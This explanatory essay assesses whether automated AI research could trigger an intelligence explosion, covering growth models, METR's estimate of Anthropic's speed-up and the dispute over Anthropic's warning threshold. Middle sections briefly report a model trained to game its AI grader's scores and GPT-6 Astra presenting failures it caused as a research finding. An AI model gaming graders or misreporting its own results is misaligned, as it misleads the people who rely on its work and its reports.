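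Missing data could cap progress in some fields, because people have never written down much of what they know. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the lack of training data above human level would slow an explosion but not stop it.

Intelligence may have limits. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

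Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Progress could also resume after a plateau if someone invented a new kind of algorithm or built more chips. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limits of software to be only slightly above the level of the first fully automated researchers. They argue that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible.

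A ceiling may give little warning. In the standard equation for growth that levels off,

growth rate of A = k(1 − A/K)

k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is a tenth of K, growth still has 90% of its initial speed. If the ceiling were 11 factors of ten away, the first ten would look almost perfectly exponential. Other equations slow down earlier, but a period of steady growth wouldn't show how much room was left.

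### When the measure creates the explosion

Whether progress looks explosive can depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 Elo points a player gains multiplies their odds against a given opponent by ten. A chess program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Both descriptions are correct, so calling progress "faster than exponential" means little without specifying the measure.

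Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice between ratings and odds. If a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm, so switching between these two scales can't remove the infinity, but other changes of scale can. A system that succeeds at 99% of its tasks fails on average once in every 100, and one that succeeds at 99.9% fails once in every 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. Improving from 99% to 100% therefore produces a singularity in the number of tasks between failures, but adds only one percentage point to the success rate.

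Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test perfectly at any length. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. A graph of time horizons could therefore rise sharply without an intelligence explosion.

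Even a good measure of capability can't show in advance that growth will be singular, meaning that it would reach infinity by a finite date. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is finite on every date, though many people would conclude from the first three months that capability was heading for infinity. Growth rates over a limited period are still evidence about whether progress is accelerating. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for post-training on checkable tasks, to learn how far progress could go.

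### Very fast but finite progress

Ord's argument makes singular growth much less likely, but AI progress could still be fast. If automation only made everything happen ten times faster, the shape of the curve would stay the same, but a decade of progress would happen every year. This could be done by cutting a three-month training run to nine days and the year between major models to five weeks, or by keeping the rounds long and making much larger gains in each. Ord considers such large jumps dangerous in their own right, because society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate ability before far more powerful ones arrived.

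## Whether automated AI research would spread to other intellectual work

Good's machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity from the start, but the AI in recent versions of the argument may be expert only at AI research. A law firm would benefit from such a system only if its successors were also better at law, however fast it improved them.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving its own algorithms. Better algorithms may also make a model better at managing a business, but that skill doesn't help with further improvements. AI could therefore speed up its own development without getting much better at most intellectual work.

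How much broad capabilities gain depends on the pass-through, p, which is the percentage by which they rise when software quality rises by 1%:

growth rate of broad capabilities = p × growth rate of software quality

If p stays constant, progress in broad capabilities speeds up along with software progress. But suppose each doubling of software quality makes software progress 20% faster and lowers p by 30%. Broad progress then gets 16% slower with each doubling, since 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. In this example, p could fall by up to about 17% per doubling before broad progress began to slow.

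Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could make p fall. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger training runs might produce superhuman algorithm designers. Larger runs might not be enough for practical work where good training data is scarcer.

Their best guess from past data is that the pass-through has been roughly constant. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen steadily as training compute grew by many orders of magnitude. They assume that better algorithms affect scores in the same way as more compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that software gains depend on scale, which casts doubt on this assumption. The index may also be the wrong measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that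 are easy to grade, so a steady rise in scores is weak evidence about work that is hard to grade.

The line between the two kinds of capability is blurry. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would plausibly include much of mathematics and coding, where answers are also easy to check. The acceleration would then affect the real economy, but very unevenly, and the gains might eventually spread to other work.

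### Growth spurts

AI may also be better at some parts of AI R&D than at others, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, bursts of acceleration that later stall. A spurt can end even if the part that AI improves could keep improving indefinitely, because another part starts to limit overall progress.

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. The costs of the two processes add up:

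| Efficiency of the second process | Computing power needed in total | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 100% | 1 |
| 2 times today's | 75% | 1.33 times today's |
| 10 times | 55% | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50.5% | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 50% | 2 times |

The first doubling of the second process's efficiency makes training 33% more efficient overall. Raising it from 10 times to 100 times its original level adds only about 9%. Amdahl's law applies here to computing power, as it did earlier to working time. Progress would stall unless AI also started to improve the first process, though the early gains alone might look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

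Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run. They expect smaller boosts in designing new network architectures, which take many resources to test.

A test by Epoch AI suggests that inventing new training methods is one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an evaluation in which AI agents try to find a technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models have never seen. In the first version, the human technique trained a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The result is early and covers only one technique, and the agents may have been unlucky in the ideas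 they tried.

If some AI R&D is as open-ended as other kinds of research, an intelligence explosion may not stay confined to AI research. AI that was good only at optimising a given score would probably speed up progress for a while and then stall. AI that could do all of AI R&D would need some of the judgement that other professions require. This requirement would make a full explosion harder to start, but more likely to spread to other intellectual work once it had started.

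### Why verifiable tasks are easier to train on

A verifiable task is one whose result people or programs can check quickly and reliably. Such tasks suit training environments, where a model learns from its own attempts, because a great many attempts must be scored. If a lawyer spent an hour grading each of a million draft contracts, the grading would take about 500 years of full-time work. A program can check proofs or run tests on code without that labour.

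The scores also have to be right. Two experienced lawyers may disagree about which draft is better. The results of a management decision may take years to appear, and by then so much else has changed that nobody can be sure what the decision contributed.

AI companies can use another model as the grader, but this works poorly where expert judgement matters most. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science returned 25,139 sets of ratings of AI-generated research ideas derived from their own recent papers. AI graders agreed only weakly with the experts. The ideas were weakest in fields with competing schools of thought, where researchers have to interpret evidence in context. Senior social scientists were the most critical.

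A model trained against a flawed grader may simply learn to get high scores from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but bad at working out what a user wants. This is one commentator's impression, though it is what one would expect from training on whatever is easiest to score.

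### Proofs and office work

Mathematics is among the most verifiable kinds of intellectual work, and AI did extraordinarily well at it in 2026. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, in December. The main result is proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Finding a proof can take great imagination, but the model can check whether the finished proof is valid without an expert's help.

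However, subjects that are easy to check aren't always equally easy for AI. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its own staff do. In an earlier trial, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his own tasks, and AI failed them all. The organisation then built a larger set, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

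- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- planning research

Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch AI graded AI models' work against the standards it applies to its employees. The score is the percentage of criteria the work met, and Epoch could safely hand over a task only at 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. If a person had submitted any of this work, Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

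In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the two newer models in the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82% and 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The two newest models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index but differ by 17 points on office work, which is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of broad capabilities.

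The models' weaknesses were mostly failures of research judgement. Hong found that they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to learn by grading their own work.

A mistake from October shows how such weaknesses can ruin a study. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. All the code might have worked, but the conclusion was wrong because GPT-6 Astra didn't check whether its own set-up had caused the result.

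These tests are more realistic than most benchmarks, but they cover only a few kinds of work at one small research organisation. Epoch AI's staff wrote the grading lists and presumably prefer work that resembles their own. The tests include no law, management or laboratory science, so they don't measure how far behind AI is in those fields.

Tax work seems to pose a similar problem. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a set of 50 simulated tax jobs from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. In one job, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American sellers can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they have lived in the property for two of the previous five years. An AI agent correctly concluded that both dates would qualify. But it didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so a long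 delay could be expensive. A good adviser would have told her this even though she hadn't asked.

### Whether the gains would carry over

The best reply is that an intelligence explosion would change how AI learns. People learn professional judgement from far fewer examples than current models need. If automated researchers found a learning method that needed no more examples than people do, the shortage of expert grading would matter much less, because a few hundred well-chosen cases might be enough. Such a method would help in law as well as in AI research, just as the transformer proved useful far beyond translation. Nobody has shown that one is close, but automated AI researchers would be looking for better learning methods.

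AI could also build training environments for open-ended work. Surge AI's tax jobs show how this might work. An expert creates a client's records, hides a problem in them and lists what good advice should contain, including the deadline. A program or a model can then check an answer against the list. People do much of this work now and must repeat it for every profession. If AI could build thousands of realistic cases for each profession, it would be much easier to train models for many jobs whose results are now hard to check.

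There is some evidence that models can learn judgement from experts. The study that Evans reports trained a fairly small model to grade research ideas, using ratings from the scientists it surveyed. The model beat the strongest general models by up to 27% and closed the gap with human peer reviewers in consistency. But the scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own, and to care more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained on such ratings may learn what researchers like to read rather than what will turn out to be important.

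Even where AI can check its own results, it may lack good ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for 12 weeks and wrote 936 papers. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the agents did the coding and writing. Most of the experiments were on small language models, so the agents could check results by running code, and they did so carefully. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly revised their own claims before publishing. But the study's agents produced few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

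AI also appears to be improving outside mathematics and coding. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's best score on Epoch AI's office work tasks, which were chosen to be realistic, rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds. That is very fast progress if the two rounds are comparable.

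Broad capabilities therefore seem to be improving quickly but lagging behind narrow ones. An intelligence explosion might close the gap by producing better learning methods, or widen it if most of the new research effort went into whatever was easiest to measure. Company managers would partly determine which happens, because they would choose what the automated researchers work on.

### The economic loop

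If AI becomes useful across the economy, a second feedback loop gets stronger. Better AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which improve AI further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this loop together with the research loops that improve AI software and computer chips in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden also produced Forethought's estimates of the size of an explosion, and one of their co-authors, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic.

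Their condition for explosive growth is that every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. The return may come directly from making goods or indirectly from research that makes other sectors more productive. Sectors that could not accelerate by themselves may therefore do so together.

Take two sectors, AI software and chip technology, with invented numbers. For a technology to keep growing at the same percentage rate, a version that is 1% better has to improve by a 1% larger amount each year. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software raises its own yearly gain by only 0.6%, because further improvements are getting harder to find. By itself, software then slows down, and so does chip technology if it follows the same rule. But better software also helps engineers design chips, and better chips let AI researchers run more experiments. What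 happens depends on the strength of this link:

| Gain from a 1% improvement in the sector itself | Gain from a 1% improvement in the other sector | Total | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | none | 0.6% | 32% longer than the last |
| 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7% longer |
| 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7% less time |

In the last row, both technologies accelerate although neither could do so alone. When the sectors differ, let a and d be the effects of the two sectors on themselves, both below 1, and b and c their effects on each other. The pair accelerates if

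b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

In the last row of the table, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Because b and c are multiplied, each sector has to improve the other. If better software improved chips but better chips did not improve software, the left side would be zero and neither sector could accelerate indefinitely. With more than two sectors, economists put all such effects in a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, exceeds 1.

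To apply their model to the real economy, Davidson and colleagues need data on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. They find that explosive growth would require AI to do only 13% of tasks, if it did the same share in every sector. If AI did 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished unusually slowly.

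The 13% figure depends on a generous assumption. The model behind it sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1, so tasks that only people can do never put a hard limit on output. With σ below 1, growth trails off as AI labour becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter in practice, but they show that AI can still overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. That again raises the question of whether AI can learn open-ended work.

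Crossing the threshold also may not bring rapid change. In the last row of the example, the two technologies would have to improve ten-billion-fold before their growth rate rose tenfold. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy close to the threshold might take many decades to explode. But they also calculate that fully automating software research, with a little automation elsewhere, could lead to singular growth within six years. That calculation ignores bottlenecks, so it is closer to a fastest case than a forecast.

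So far, there is little sign of the loop in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about how slowly organisations change, the effect could stay small for years after AI becomes capable of the work.

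AI companies can use AI to speed up their own research before it spreads to other intellectual work. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, though Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still finance most of their spending. Investors can pay for chips long before AI has much effect on law or medicine, but they may stop if that effect takes too long.

### When AI might do all intellectual work

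Forecasts for the automation of intellectual work differ by about two decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens during this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predictions.

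Two co-founders of Google DeepMind expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

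Part of the difference comes from the milestones. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation in which AI does so. AI could surpass nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers by 2030 and still not reach the milestone until the late 2040s. Mollick (2026) uses a much lower bar in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requiring AI to match most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick thinks Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

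Hassabis's definition is more demanding than Mollick's, so the different milestones probably don't explain the whole gap. Company leaders see unreleased models and know what their researchers are working on, but they also gain when investors expect rapid progress. The panel had less inside knowledge and answered before the mathematical results of late 2026. Its dates would be later if they included the possibility that AI doesn't reach the milestone this century.

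Both groups could be nearly right if an intelligence explosion were narrow at first. AI might take over AI R&D by the end of the decade, as many people at the companies expect, and then need many more years to surpass the best professionals in the last few occupations.

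## What the evidence of acceleration shows so far

AI progress could speed up because AI does more of the research, or because companies hire more people, buy more chips or find a better way to train models. Even if AI is the cause, the speed-up might not last if companies stopped hiring and buying chips. The evidence from 2026 is fairly strong that progress at one leading company has sped up. It is weaker on how much of the speed-up AI caused, and weakest on whether progress would keep accelerating with people and chips held constant.

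### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the company's own figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team mostly used for data analysis.

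The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the team shared this judgement. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which AI does much better than open-ended work.

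Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's team found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers speed up. METR could still disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions.

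Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions might cost it future access. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's team didn't ask to test the unreleased models. These are reasons for caution, but none suggests that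 METR exaggerated. An evaluator that feared losing access would be more likely to understate an uncomfortable finding.

### How firm the doubling is

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date on which most Anthropic employees could first use it, which let the team include models that the company never released. It then compared the slope before and after October 2025:

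| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Analysis choices, such as assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, matter more, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 arose either because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

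At the new pace, Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year, double the old pace of about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on Epoch AI's original index, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. If the two scales match, the old pace was equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective training compute each year, and the new pace is equivalent to almost a 90-fold increase.

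Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Including recent unreleased internal models makes that reading hard to defend and raises an earlier estimate of the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump may still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The post also suggests that two of the unreleased models are different versions of models already on the graph, which would leave fewer independent data points. Distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope matters for forecasts, because moving to a larger type of model raises the score once, while a steeper slope keeps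 raising it.

Epoch AI found an acceleration in public data on three of four measures of AI capability. On those three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, because several curves fit each measure well. It also could not identify the cause, because companies began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months.

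All of these measures depend on tests that models can still fail. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the models now get nearly everything right. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with METR's own evaluations of public models. Saturation makes it harder to tell whether progress has slowed or the tests have stopped measuring it.

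Another approach is to count discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush published a study in METR's *Notes*, a series of preliminary research updates. They used public records to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Outsiders can see these records without a company's permission, and a new theorem or a newly found software flaw is useful in a way that a benchmark score isn't.

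But a count of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking, how much they spend and how quickly they publish. Unless someone weights the results by importance, a minor result counts as much as a major one. A rising count could show that AI has become useful for research, but not that AI companies are improving it any faster.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, it would be about 1.2 times without the extra help from AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and most of its reasons are redacted. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

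The interviews show how AI could speed up research and why it is hard to attribute the whole speed-up to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no shared view of how much AI contributed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs of it doing so. So far, AI has sped up research mainly by helping people.

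METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the slope changed. In November 2026, nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the main factor might be a training improvement that OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later.

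This explanation fits the timing, and nobody attributes OpenAI's earlier speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. But the explanation relies on sparse public data, and METR based its judgement on internal evidence as well as the graph. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Better training could have started the acceleration in 2025, and AI assistance could have become the main reason the pace was still high a year later.

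Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training final models, but experiments use computing power too. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses an equation in which

software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

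If labour and compute grow by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI labour. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half, and says the conclusion does not depend on the exact equation.

The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the company's actual spending on experiments would be better evidence. If the company bought the chips because AI was useful, AI could still fairly be credited with speeding up progress. But that doesn't help predict what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, where the additional labour would have to produce the whole speedup.

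### Why reported speed-ups mislead

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In METR's (2026) survey of a wider group of technical workers, the median person reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

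Speed and value differ because people with a fast assistant take on jobs that were not worth doing before. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take works ten times as fast, but may learn little from the nine extra charts. Respondents also have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and few of them have worked without it recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study that found AI made programmers less productive.

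The meaning of a reported productivity multiple is often unclear too. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a strict interpretation of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in the spring. Under this interpretation, the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking, meetings and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was worth that much.

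Records of work avoid some of these problems, but they still need interpretation. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If each line is as useful as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and it doubts that each line is as useful as before.

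A large gain for each researcher could nevertheless fit with a mere doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that computing power and software efficiency each normally provide half of the growth in effective training compute. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If software normally provides two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
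2. Research labour and experimental compute are about equally important to software progress. If only labour increases, its effect is the square root of the increase, so labour has to rise by a factor of between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, the increase needed to keep up the pace is larger, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra compares the result, which is close to the employees' own estimate of 12, to a place where ten days pass for the researchers for every day outside. The calculation assumes that AI labour caused the whole speed-up and that experimental compute did not grow faster. If experimental compute had risen in step with labour, software could improve three times as fast with only three times the labour. In that case, both figures might be too high and their agreement a coincidence.

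### The dispute over Anthropic's warning threshold

Whether the pace of progress has doubled has practical consequences because Anthropic made it part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AI R&D reaches the policy's early-warning threshold if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, or if the company expects it to be. In either case, it must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more computing power or other inputs.

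In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, though the speed-up was still less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed twofold.

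METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

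The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The real disagreement between METR and Anthropic is about how a company should report an estimate so close to its own limit. METR has the better argument, because a reader of the public report would have had no reason to think that Anthropic's best guess was almost exactly at the threshold.

By early November the company's position had changed. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its registration filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks, based on METR's findings, that it already has. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, but METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow then, which would make the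 increase look too large. But AI may already have been helping in 2025, which would make the increase look too small.

A threshold of this kind is useful because acceleration can begin before full automation. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking this possibility. But nobody can yet measure progress precisely enough to tell when it crosses the threshold, which a warning based on one number requires.

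### What one more point of capability is worth

None of the evidence so far shows whether the loop could keep accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms is above 1:

returns to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

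Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research, the r of earlier sections, at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. This term, which is 6.5 in the formula's notation, is their best-measured one, although Gundlach and colleagues' results cast some doubt on it.

The remaining term is how much an additional point on the index raises research productivity. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if adopting the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

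To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. They assume that AI then gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point was worth

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%

With these numbers, a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capability by 0.065 points, which raises research effort by about 0.6%. But at r = 1, research effort would have to rise by 1% to keep the growth rate steady, because the next improvements are harder to find. Progress would therefore slow down if nobody hired more people or bought more chips. The feedback loop has a little over half the strength needed to keep growth steady, well above Naam's estimate of one-tenth to one-fifth.

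The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. It is based on the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. It also counts a gain in people's work as a gain in all research, which needs computing power too. The staff were also describing their work with Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher on the index, the same gain was spread over more than 16 points.

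But the threshold could also be wrong. It depends on how fast software efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that vary widely. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the condition becomes:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
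| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% would be enough, so the calibration can't rule out that the condition already holds. But for it to hold, either past software progress must have been very fast or AI must contribute more than the surveys suggest.

The link between capability and research is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, but they describe a way to estimate it from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the importance of automated researchers should equal their share of R&D spending. Multiplying that share by γ, a measure of how much better an automated researcher becomes with each capability point, gives the research gain per point. Estimates of γ from older studies range from 0.15 to 0.3. For a research gain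 of 15% per point, a company would have to spend about half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

They expect the gain per point to be rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could not help them at all. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of computing power for coding agents also suggests that agents have become more valuable.

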